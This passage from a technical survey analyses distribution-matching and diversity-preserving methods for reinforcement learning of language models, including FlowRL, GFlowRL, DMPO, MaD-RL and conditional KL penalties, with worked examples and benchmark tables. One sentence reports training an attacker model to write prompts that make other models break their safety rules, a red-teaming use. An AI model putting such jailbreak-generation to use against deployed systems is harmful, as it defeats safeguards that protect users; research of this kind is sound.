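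| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The standard errors are about 0.1 for the score and 0.25 for the number of distinct kinds, so only the forward KL version is clearly ahead of ordinary training on either measure. None of the trained models gave answers as varied in meaning as the original model's.

The last test used a model that writes chemical formulas for possible drugs. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein with ease of synthesis, and the researchers counted how many different high-scoring molecules the model found. Adding MARA to REINVENT, an established method, raised the count by 4 to 12% across two tasks and two score thresholds. At the stricter threshold on the first task, the count rose from 1,614 to 1,796, though REINVENT alone varied by about 400 between runs. Broader measures of chemical variety hardly changed.

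### Expected reward and the lead of common answers

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, put the blame on maximising average reward itself. They start from the REINFORCE updates that, with one adjustable score per answer, raised B's score nine times as fast as C's. The logarithm of the ratio of two answers is the difference between their scores, so under exact gradient training it changes at the rate

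π(x)(r(x) − r̄) − π(y)(r(y) − r̄)

This is 0.168 for B and C at the start, so B's lead grows. Following the rates exactly, without sampling noise or a penalty, gives these results.

| Share of correct answers | Probability of B | Probability of C | Ratio of B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (start) | 0.27 | 0.03 | 9 |
| 90% | 0.877 | 0.023 | 37 |
| 99% | 0.982 | 0.008 | 120 |
| 99.99% | 0.999 | 0.0008 | 1,200 |

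Training almost eliminates C, although C earns the maximum reward throughout. This happens only if some answers are wrong, because the expected update is zero once every answer is correct. Sinha and colleagues are therefore mistaken when they argue that equal rewards alone make collapse inevitable. They are also mistaken when they say in their abstract that the log ratio changes linearly in the reward difference, because in this example the ratio grows more and more slowly as A disappears.

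They also write that the formula holds with any KL penalty, as long as the objective remains expected reward. But a penalty changes the objective, and the best penalised policy keeps B and C at nine to one. The penalty may act too slowly to matter. In the last row of the table, with a β of 0.001, the upward push on C's score would be about four in a million. This could explain much of the result in the integer task, and random sampling could explain the runs that settled on the less likely answer.

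### Dividing the reward by the answer's frequency

To remove the advantage of common answers, Sinha and colleagues divide each reward by the probability of its answer, a correction they call inverse probability scaling. The weight r(x)/π(x) has an average of

Σ π(x) r(x)/π(x) = Σ r(x)

This average is the same for every policy that can produce all the rewarded answers, so its true gradient is zero. Sinha and colleagues avoid this by treating the π(x) in the weight as a fixed number during differentiation. The push on each answer's score is then

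r(x) − π(x) Σ r(y)

where the sum covers all answers. It vanishes when each answer's probability is proportional to its reward. In the three-answer example, B and C get half the probability each, and if C earns 1.1 they get 48% and 52%.

DPG treats its weight, P(x)/π(x), the same way, so inverse probability scaling is in effect DPG with the reward as P(x). Sinha and colleagues prove convergence using a function that is, up to a constant, the forward KL divergence from the reward-proportional distribution. Their method matches a distribution, although they present it as a correction to reward maximisation that needs no explicit distribution matching.

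The formula for combining the method with a KL penalty also needs careful reading. Taken literally, its reward part is constant, so the best policy would be the base model. Only the update with fixed weights balances the two aims.

A target proportional to reward also has weaknesses. It requires rewards of zero or more, and adding 1 to every reward changes the target. A thousand mediocre answers with rewards of 0.1 each would together get 99% of the probability, leaving 1% for a single excellent answer with a reward of 1.

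The practical version, IPS-GRPO, estimates each answer's probability from its share of a group. Suppose a group of 16 contains B twelve times, C twice and A twice. The method divides each B's reward by 0.75 and each C's by 0.125, which gives 1.33 and 8. The group's average is 2, so GRPO makes C more likely and B less likely, although B is correct. If C doesn't appear in the group, the method can't reward it.

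Sinha and colleagues tested this on HypoSpace, a benchmark of small problems with every valid answer listed. They used Gemma-3 4B as the policy and included a KL penalty in all methods. FlowRL is another method for matching a distribution based on rewards. The table shows the share of valid answers each trained model found.

| Method | Causal graphs | Block structures | Logical expressions |
|---|---|---|---|
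| GRPO | 16.0% | 31.6% | 9.5% |
| FlowRL | 12.8% | 26.9% | 10.7% |
| IPS-GRPO | 43.9% | 90.0% | 60.7% |

The gains are large, but the figure for causal graphs comes from the best of 15 combinations of group size and scaling cap. The other 14 ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%, with no simple pattern.

On the same two chemistry tasks, IPS-GRPO found many more good molecules than REINVENT. Sinha and colleagues didn't test ordinary GRPO there, so part of the gain could come from switching from REINVENT to GRPO. Their results also can't be ranked against MARA's, because REINVENT performed so differently in the two experiments. On one task at the lower threshold, it found 5,433 good molecules in GX-Chen and colleagues' experiment and one in Sinha and colleagues'.

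Unlike MARA, inverse probability scaling uses the probability of each outcome rather than of each text. In one demonstration, an agent on a grid could reach one goal by 35 paths and another by 7, for the same reward. If every successful path were equally likely, the agent would reach the first goal 83% of the time. An agent trained using GRPO with an entropy bonus almost always went to the first goal. One trained using IPS-GRPO reached both about equally often, but took only a few of the possible paths.

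Someone has to define what counts as the same outcome, which is easy for integers and graphs but hard for essays. If the program treats every essay as a separate outcome, each has a frequency of one in 16. The scaling then multiplies all the rewards by 16, and GRPO cancels this factor when it divides by the standard deviation.

### Every answer keeps some probability

Some papers, however, claim to prove that a KL penalty prevents collapse. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* trains a generator to write subtly wrong reasoning steps while another model learns to detect them. It argues that the exponential factor in the target is never zero, so if the base model gives every output some probability, the best policy does too and can't collapse.

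This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result because a probability can be positive and still be negligible. Z is at most exp(r_max/β), where r_max is the highest possible reward, so

p(x) ≥ a(x) exp(−[r_max − r(x)]/β)

The generator's rewards range from −1 to 1. With a β of 0.1 and no entropy bonus, the bound guarantees only that the lowest-scoring outputs keep at least two billionths of their original probability.

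For answers with the highest reward, however, the exponential is 1, so the bound makes each of them at least as likely under the target as under the base model. With a right-or-wrong checker, C can't fall below 3%. The reply therefore refutes the claim that the target itself eliminates correct answers with equal rewards. But the bound still lets B become much rarer when C earns 1.1, and it doesn't cover a training run that doesn't reach the target.

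*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without stored answers, where the reward is agreement with the majority of the policy's own answers. A policy could earn this reward by always giving the same answer, so the method stops training on the answer tokens. The policy could still force agreement by collapsing its reasoning, but the paper proves that the KL penalty for doing so grows at least in proportion to the length of the reasoning.

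The proof assumes that such a collapse changes a fixed fraction of the tokens, and it doesn't compare the KL penalty with the reward. If 500 tokens each add 0.05 nats, the KL divergence is 25 nats, but with a β of 0.001 the penalty is only 0.025. The divergence may also nearly stop growing, as it did for Cohen and colleagues' silent teacher.

### When one answer is enough

Concentration is harmless when only one answer is correct and the policy has found it. GX-Chen and colleagues ask that every high-reward answer have a high probability, and a policy that always writes the only correct answer meets that standard. Concentration is riskier while the model is still learning, because a line of reasoning it doesn't need for current problems may be the only one that solves a harder problem later.

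In drug discovery, a repeated molecule can use up a compute-intensive simulation without adding a candidate. But someone who wants one proof loses nothing if the model always gives the same good one. A target that makes C 2,400 times as likely as B works well for this person if C's advantage of 0.1 is real, but if the advantage is an error in the reward model, a model that matches the target will almost always give the worse proof.

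## Distribution matching is tried on large models, 2025 to 2026

GDC, which first trained GPT-2 toward a chosen target distribution, used short texts and models of roughly 100 million parameters. From 2025, several groups applied distribution matching to reasoning models with billions of parameters. Some kept the target of KL-penalised training and changed the loss. Others matched the policy to a target within each group of sampled answers, or trained the model to produce fixed shares of particular kinds of answer.

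### FlowRL's target and loss

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *FlowRL*, start from a target in which a text's probability depends only on its reward. Before training, they multiply it by the base model's probability, which gives

p(x) = a(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

This is the target that Korbak and colleagues had derived for KL-penalised reward maximisation. (Zhu and colleagues write β for the inverse of the penalty coefficient and set it to 15, so β as used here is about 0.067.)

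Taking logarithms shows that a policy matches the target when, for every text it can produce,

log Z + log[π(x)/a(x)] − r(x)/β = 0

FlowRL samples texts from the policy and trains the policy to reduce the square of the left-hand side. This squared error, called the trajectory balance loss, comes from generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to build objects such as molecules with probabilities proportional to a score. In GFlowNet terms, a flow of size Z enters at the start of a text and divides at every token according to the policy's probabilities. Training succeeds when the flow that reaches each finished text equals that text's weight, a(x) exp(r(x)/β).

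Nobody can calculate Z for a real model, so FlowRL uses a small three-layer network to estimate log Z from the language model's internal representation of the prompt. It trains this network and the policy together.

In the three-answer example with β at 1, log Z is 0.416. When the policy still equals the base model, the left-hand side is 0.416 for the wrong answer A and −0.584 for the correct answers B and C. Training lowers the probability of A and raises those of B and C until all three values are zero. The probabilities are then 0.462 for A, 0.484 for B and 0.054 for C.

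### The same optimum by another route

Zhu and colleagues state that they minimise reverse KL, because they can sample from the policy but not from the target. Let δ(x) be the left-hand side above. The gradient of its square is 2δ(x) ∇log π(x), and averaging over the policy's samples gives

2 E[δ(x) ∇log π(x)] = −(2/β) E[(r(x) − β log[π(x)/a(x)]) ∇log π(x)]

The log Z term disappears because ∇log π(x) averages to zero. The remaining terms form the REINFORCE gradient for Ziegler and colleagues' modified reward, with a minus sign because training minimises a loss. The learned normaliser therefore acts as a baseline when samples come from the current policy, and a poor estimate of it makes the updates noisier without changing their average.

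FlowRL in this form has the same optimum as KL-penalised training. It keeps B nine times as likely as C, whereas Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation would make them equal. FlowRL is described as sampling in proportion to reward, which fits the first version of its target, before the base model was included.

The loss that Zhu and colleagues actually used differs in three ways. One is that it divides each text's log ratio by the text's length, because answers of up to 8,000 tokens otherwise produced enormous gradients. At the optimum, this multiplies the reward's effect on a text's log probability by the text's length. For answers of 1,000 tokens, a β of 1/15 acts like a β of 1/15,000, and the target distribution gives wrong answers almost no probability.

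Dividing by length also favours longer correct answers. Suppose the base model answers correctly 10% of the time, usually in about 1,000 tokens. A correct answer 100 tokens longer would gain about 26% relative to the others.

They also normalise rewards within each group, as GRPO does. This widens the gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers when either kind is rare, so the target distribution shifts as accuracy changes. They reuse answers from slightly older policies and correct for this with clipped weights, so the equivalence with reverse KL is only approximate.

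FlowRL differs more clearly from GRPO without a KL penalty, which stops updating once every answer in a group is correct. If B and C have reached probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, FlowRL still raises C, because C has gained less than B relative to the base model. GRPO with a KL penalty in its reward would also raise C.

### Accuracy in mathematics and code

Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on mathematics. For code, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics figures are averages over six test sets.

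| Test | Before training | PPO | GRPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7B, one attempt | 23.0% | 32.0% | 32.5% | 35.6% |
| Mathematics, 32B, one attempt | 22.7% | 43.3% | 38.3% | 48.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, one attempt | 30.7% | 35.1% | 32.8% | 37.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, 16 attempts | 49.5% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 56.3% |

The paper's headline gains, 10.0 points over GRPO and 5.1 over PPO, come from the larger model. FlowRL did much better on MATH-500 and a set of olympiad problems, but worse than PPO and GRPO on AMC 2023 at both model sizes.

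When GPT-4o-mini judged how much the solutions to competition problems differed, FlowRL scored nearly twice as high as PPO. In one example, the model trained with GRPO applied the same inequality three times and failed, while the model trained with FlowRL tried a symmetric case and reached the answer.

Greater variety may not be the main source of FlowRL's improvement over GRPO. Variety should matter more when a model gets many attempts, but on LiveCodeBench FlowRL's lead was 4.7 points with one attempt and 4.0 with sixteen. In Sinha and colleagues' experiments, FlowRL also found fewer valid answers than GRPO on two of their three tasks.

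The correction for reused answers mattered more than the choice between FlowRL and GRPO. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 35.6% to 26.7%, well below GRPO's. The experiment also lacked a KL-penalised baseline tuned to the same target, so it can't show that distribution matching caused the improvement.

### Replacing the normaliser with noise

*GFlowRL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether FlowRL's learned normaliser was useful by replacing its output with random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1. In mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.2% with the noise and 35.6% with the learned network. The derivation above explains why this can work, since independent noise multiplied by ∇log π(x) also averages to zero.

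Their conclusion that the network contributes almost nothing is less convincing for the larger, 32-billion-parameter model, where using random numbers instead lowered the average from 48.4% to 44.7%. It also isn't clear why replacing the normaliser with a constant gave only 25.3% on the smaller model, when random numbers worked.

Liu and colleagues object mainly that the network makes training unstable. In a 421-step FlowRL run, the size of the gradient exceeded a million at 55 steps, while with GRPO it never rose above about 6.

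A second test used an artificial target with three separate peaks in 100 dimensions. After 500 training steps, GRPO had concentrated on one peak. FlowRL had not found the peaks, with or without the learned network, and its samples were spread almost uniformly. Liu and colleagues' method, GFlowRL, spread its samples over several peaks. FlowRL would have scored well on a measure of variety alone, but its wide spread in this test reflects slow learning.

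GFlowRL removes the network and estimates log Z from the group of answers already sampled for each question, as the average of

r(x)/β − log[π(x)/a(x)]

When the policy matches the target, this quantity equals log Z for every text. Before that, its average is below log Z by exactly KL(π‖p). Multiplying this average by β gives the group's average penalised reward, so GFlowRL in its simplest form is KL-penalised reward training with a group average as the baseline. Liu and colleagues note that this baseline resembles GRPO's and prove that the method's fixed point is the same target.

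The proof leaves out the division by length. The paper's formulas use whole-text log ratios in the estimate of log Z but per-token log ratios in the loss. If all answers have the same length, the resulting loss can't be zero for any policy that differs from the base model.

GFlowRL also clips the largest errors. Its results in mathematics were as follows.

| Estimate of log Z | 7B | 32B |
|---|---|---|
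| Learned network (FlowRL) | 35.6% | 48.4% |
| Random noise | 36.2% | 44.7% |
| Group average (GFlowRL) | 40.9% | 50.4% |

The last figure is the average of the six scores in the paper's table, though the text of the paper gives 49.4%. Without clipping, the smaller model scored 37.0%, so clipping accounts for most of GFlowRL's lead over FlowRL at that size.

GFlowRL also trained two Qwen3 mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The 30-billion-parameter model scored 78.3% with GFlowRL and 75.8% with GRPO, and the 235-billion-parameter model scored 83.4% with GFlowRL and 82.4% with GRPO. FlowRL failed to converge on either model. It also failed on a task with a noisier reward, writing prompts that make other models break their safety rules. GFlowRL slightly outperformed the best earlier attacker on that task.

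On 408 programming competition problems, Liu and colleagues compared a 14-billion-parameter GFlowRL model with DeepCoder, a model trained from the same starting point with a version of GRPO. With 16 attempts per problem, GFlowRL solved 257 and DeepCoder 151. In several of the paper's examples, DeepCoder never produced a finished program, so part of the gap may come from unfinished answers rather than a narrower range of ideas. On LiveCodeBench, GFlowRL's 7-billion-parameter model beat GRPO by 5.9 points with one attempt and 5.7 with 16.

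Liu and colleagues list a KL coefficient of zero for GRPO. Their comparisons therefore show that combining a pull toward the base model, a different baseline and clipping can outperform GRPO without a KL penalty. They don't show whether distribution matching is better than a well-implemented KL penalty.

### Matching within a group of answers

*Beyond Mode Collapse* criticises FlowRL for still minimising reverse KL and proposes DMPO, which approximates forward KL within each group of answers the policy samples for a question. Each answer gets a target share proportional to exp(r(x)/α), where α controls how strongly reward affects the shares. With α at 1, a group containing A, B and C once each has target shares of 16%, 42% and 42%. The target doesn't depend on the base model, so answers with equal rewards get equal shares.

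The program then calculates the policy's share for each answer by averaging the log probabilities of the answer's tokens, exponentiating the average and normalising over the group. It multiplies the squared difference between the two sets of shares by a weight and adds the result to GRPO's loss.

Because the loss averages log probabilities over tokens, it does little to even out the probabilities of long answers. Suppose B and C each have 100 tokens and the policy writes B nine times as often as C. Their average log probabilities differ by only log(9)/100, or 0.022, so the calculated shares differ by about 2%. A reward difference of 1, by contrast, requires the average log probabilities to differ by 1, which over 100 tokens makes the correct answer e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the wrong one. The paper's claim that perfect matching makes the policy sample in proportion to exp(r(x)/α) therefore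 does not hold when log probabilities are divided by length.

The paper uses squared error on the grounds that forward KL would produce unbounded gradients when the policy's share of an answer is close to zero. But with shares calculated in this way, the negative gradient of forward KL with respect to an answer's average log probability is the target share minus the policy's share, which never exceeds 1. Squared error multiplies a similar difference by the policy's share, so its gradient shrinks as an answer becomes rare, and it loses the property that made forward KL attractive. Neither loss can restore an answer that doesn't appear in the group.

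DMPO's main tests were combinatorial problems such as finding short routes, where many solutions are valid but few are nearly optimal. The paper scored solutions by how close they came to a standard solver's. DMPO reached 43.9% on text problems, against 40.1% for GRPO, and 43.1% against 38.4% on problems presented as images. The paper also reports gains of 2.0% in mathematics and 2.3% on tasks unlike those in training. These results, which measure only solution quality, suggest that the added loss helps the policy find better solutions. The calculation above makes it doubtful that matching a distribution over whole answers is the reason.

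### Choosing the proportions

*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) has the same aim as GDC's gender-balance constraint. A developer sorts outputs into categories by a feature such as the language of a solution, and sets a target share for each category. The program samples a group of answers to each question, counts the answers in each category, and rewards those from categories below their target share.

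The reward depends on the divergence chosen to compare the requested and observed shares, just as Go and colleagues' pseudo-rewards for whole texts depend on the chosen divergence. For example, the requested share might be 20% for each of five languages, while a group of 16 solutions contains one in Hindi and twelve in English.

| Divergence | Reward for the Hindi solution | Reward for each English solution |
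|---|---|---|
| Squared difference | 0.14 | −0.55 |
| Forward KL | 2.20 | −0.73 |
| Reverse KL | 1.16 | −1.32 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.37 | −0.23 |

In a group of 16, any category that appears has an observed share of at least 1/16, so the largest reward forward KL can give here is 2.20. A language with a true share of 1% appears in 15% of groups. Before GRPO's normalisation, the average upward push on that language is therefore 15% of what exact forward KL training would give.

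Kulkarni and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the mathematics datasets GSM8K and MATH, with solutions in English, Chinese, Spanish, Hindi or French. They also trained it on CodeContests, with programs in five programming languages. The original model wrote almost everything in English or Python, so they first used supervised training to make all five languages common in each task.

One target distribution gave each category 20%. The other excluded English and Chinese, or Python and C++, and gave each remaining category a third. The reward combined closeness to the target with correctness. The next table shows accuracy with one attempt, pooled over both targets, and the median Jensen–Shannon divergence from the second target.

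| Dataset | Accuracy, correctness reward only | Accuracy, MaD-RL | Distance from target, reverse KL (nats) | Distance from target, squared difference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 86.7% | 80.2–84.0% | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| MATH | 46.7% | 38.1–45.4% | 0.007 | 0.029 |
| CodeContests | 37.9% | 31.7–35.2% | 0.006 | 0.095 |

GDC's biographies ended with 36.7% women instead of the requested 50%, a Jensen–Shannon divergence of about 0.009 nats from the target. MaD-RL's best results were closer to their targets, but MaD-RL began with every category well represented.

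When trained on correctness alone, the model shifted toward Chinese on GSM8K, Spanish on MATH and Python on CodeContests, although the reward itself didn't favour Chinese or Spanish. Controlling the mix of languages lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 8.5 points. Some of that loss is unavoidable when a developer excludes the languages in which the model does best, and the experiment can't separate it from any harm to problem solving within each language.

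No divergence was best in every experiment. When correctness also counted, reverse KL gave the closest match in five of the six combinations of dataset and target. Forward KL gave the closest match in a separate test where every category was equally correct, such as naming one of the five oceans. Kulkarni and colleagues don't know which difference between the experiments caused the reversal.

MaD-RL can apply a distributional requirement to each prompt, which the prompted version of GDC left for later work. It can also pool its counts over many prompts, which is closer to the original gender constraint. But MaD-RL fixes only the total probability of each category, whereas GDC's target fixes the probability of every biography. A model that memorised one solution per language for each question would match the requested shares perfectly, and only a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.04 discourages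 this.

In some runs, a requested category's share also fell below 2%. If every answer in a group belongs to the same category, all receive the same distributional reward, which GRPO cancels when it subtracts the group's mean reward.

### Moral reasoning

*Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether distribution matching helps most where reasonable people accept different answers. It uses MoReBench, a set of moral dilemmas with detailed scoring criteria written by people. One part covers practical dilemmas, and the other asks for reasoning within a named ethical theory. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge, trained to imitate GPT-5's scoring, supplied the rewards. These are the scores for single answers, on a scale from −1 to 1.

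| Model and test | PPO | GRPO | REINFORCE++ | DAPO | FlowRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, dilemmas | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, theories | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, dilemmas | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, theories | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.72 |

DAPO, which maximises reward without a KL penalty, beat FlowRL in every case. Zhang and colleagues also mapped high-scoring answers by meaning, and in the six cases they show, answers to moral dilemmas lay closer together than solutions to mathematics problems. They conclude that alignment doesn't inherently require methods that preserve diversity.

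This is good evidence that distribution matching doesn't automatically raise scores on open-ended questions, but weaker evidence about whether variety matters. The study measures the score of one answer and the average score of eight, and neither penalises a model for giving the same excellent answer eight times. The scoring criteria also determine which answers count as good, so a tight cluster may reflect what the criteria reward. The judge agreed with GPT-5 on 87% of decisions for the dilemmas but only 69% for the theories.

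FlowRL was also the only matching method in the study. Its optimum resembles that of a KL penalty, so the fact that DAPO beat it isn't evidence against forward KL or targets with requested proportions. FlowRL still beat PPO and GRPO in all four comparisons, so neither reward maximisation nor distribution matching was consistently better.

### When the target moves with the model

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) raise a different objection, about sampling noise, in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*. Suppose the policy has reached the two-answer target, with B at 0.9 and C at 0.1, and training continues on samples from that target. A sample of B raises B's score by 0.1, and a sample of C lowers it by 0.9. These changes average to zero, but each one still moves the policy. Under reverse KL, each sample's weight is log[p(x)/π(x)], which is zero at the target, so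 the policy doesn't change.

Huang and colleagues prove that this difference holds generally for supervised training on a teacher's outputs. Reverse KL gives less noisy updates when the student is close to the teacher, but can give much noisier ones when the student is far from it. This is because the log ratio becomes very large when the student generates text that has extremely low probability under the teacher.

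The noise near the target comes from how the gradient is estimated, and Korbak and colleagues' baseline for DPG removes that noise while keeping forward KL as the objective.

Noise does lasting damage when the target moves with the policy. In iterated self-distillation, a model writes texts, trains to imitate them, and repeats the process. The model drifts randomly, as it does in reward training when every answer is correct and there is no baseline. In each round it imitates outputs that are, on average, slightly less varied than those of the round before, and nothing pulls it back to the original mixture.

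Huang and colleagues prove that expected entropy falls in this way if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update, though individual steps can still raise it. They also gave every sample a reward of −1. Entropy declined over time, with occasional sharp drops, even though this reward makes common answers less likely whenever they appear. A distribution-matching method can therefore reduce variety without favouring any answer. A fixed target avoids this because the average update moves a policy that has drifted from the target back toward it.

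The same analysis covers training with a right-or-wrong checker. Let π⁺ be the policy restricted to its correct answers and ρ its accuracy. Then

KL(π⁺‖π) = −log ρ

Raising the logarithm of accuracy is the same as reducing the forward KL from π⁺, the distribution of the policy's own correct answers, to the policy. GDC would use the base model's correct answers as a fixed target, whereas π⁺ changes during training. If the policy stops producing C, π⁺ no longer includes it either, so matching π⁺ exactly won't bring C back.

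The restriction to correct answers also clarifies what a fall in entropy means. Huang and colleagues split the policy's entropy into three parts:

H(π) = h(ρ) + ρ H(π⁺) + (1 − ρ) H(π⁻)

Here h(ρ) is the uncertainty about whether an answer is right, and π⁻ is the policy restricted to wrong answers. In the experiments, wrong answers usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. Entropy therefore falls when accuracy rises, even if the correct answers stay as varied as before. Some of the entropy loss in earlier studies of reasoning training may have been harmless, although harmless loss can't explain a fall in pass@k.

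Huang and colleagues use this to design a penalty called conditional KL, KL(π⁺‖a⁺), where a⁺ is the reference model restricted to correct answers. The two-answer policy has an ordinary KL penalty of 1.204 nats because it eliminates the wrong answer, but its conditional KL is zero because B and C keep their original ratio. If their probabilities drift to 0.95 and 0.05, the conditional penalty rises to 0.017 nats and pushes C's probability back up.

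To estimate the penalty, the program takes each correct answer's log ratio to the reference model and subtracts the average over the correct answers in its group. Correct answers with a log ratio above the average lose reward, and those below it gain some. The penalty pulls the model toward GDC's filtered target while GRPO raises accuracy.

In tests with Qwen3-1.7B on MATH, a conditional KL penalty with a coefficient of 1 preserved the entropy of correct answers about as well as an ordinary KL penalty of 0.3, with higher accuracy. Training without a penalty did best on problems similar to the training set, but its pass@k collapsed on a much harder competition set. The conditional penalty generalised better than the ordinary one on all three test sets. These results come from one small model. The conditional penalty also has no effect on a question until at least two correct answers appear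 in the same group.
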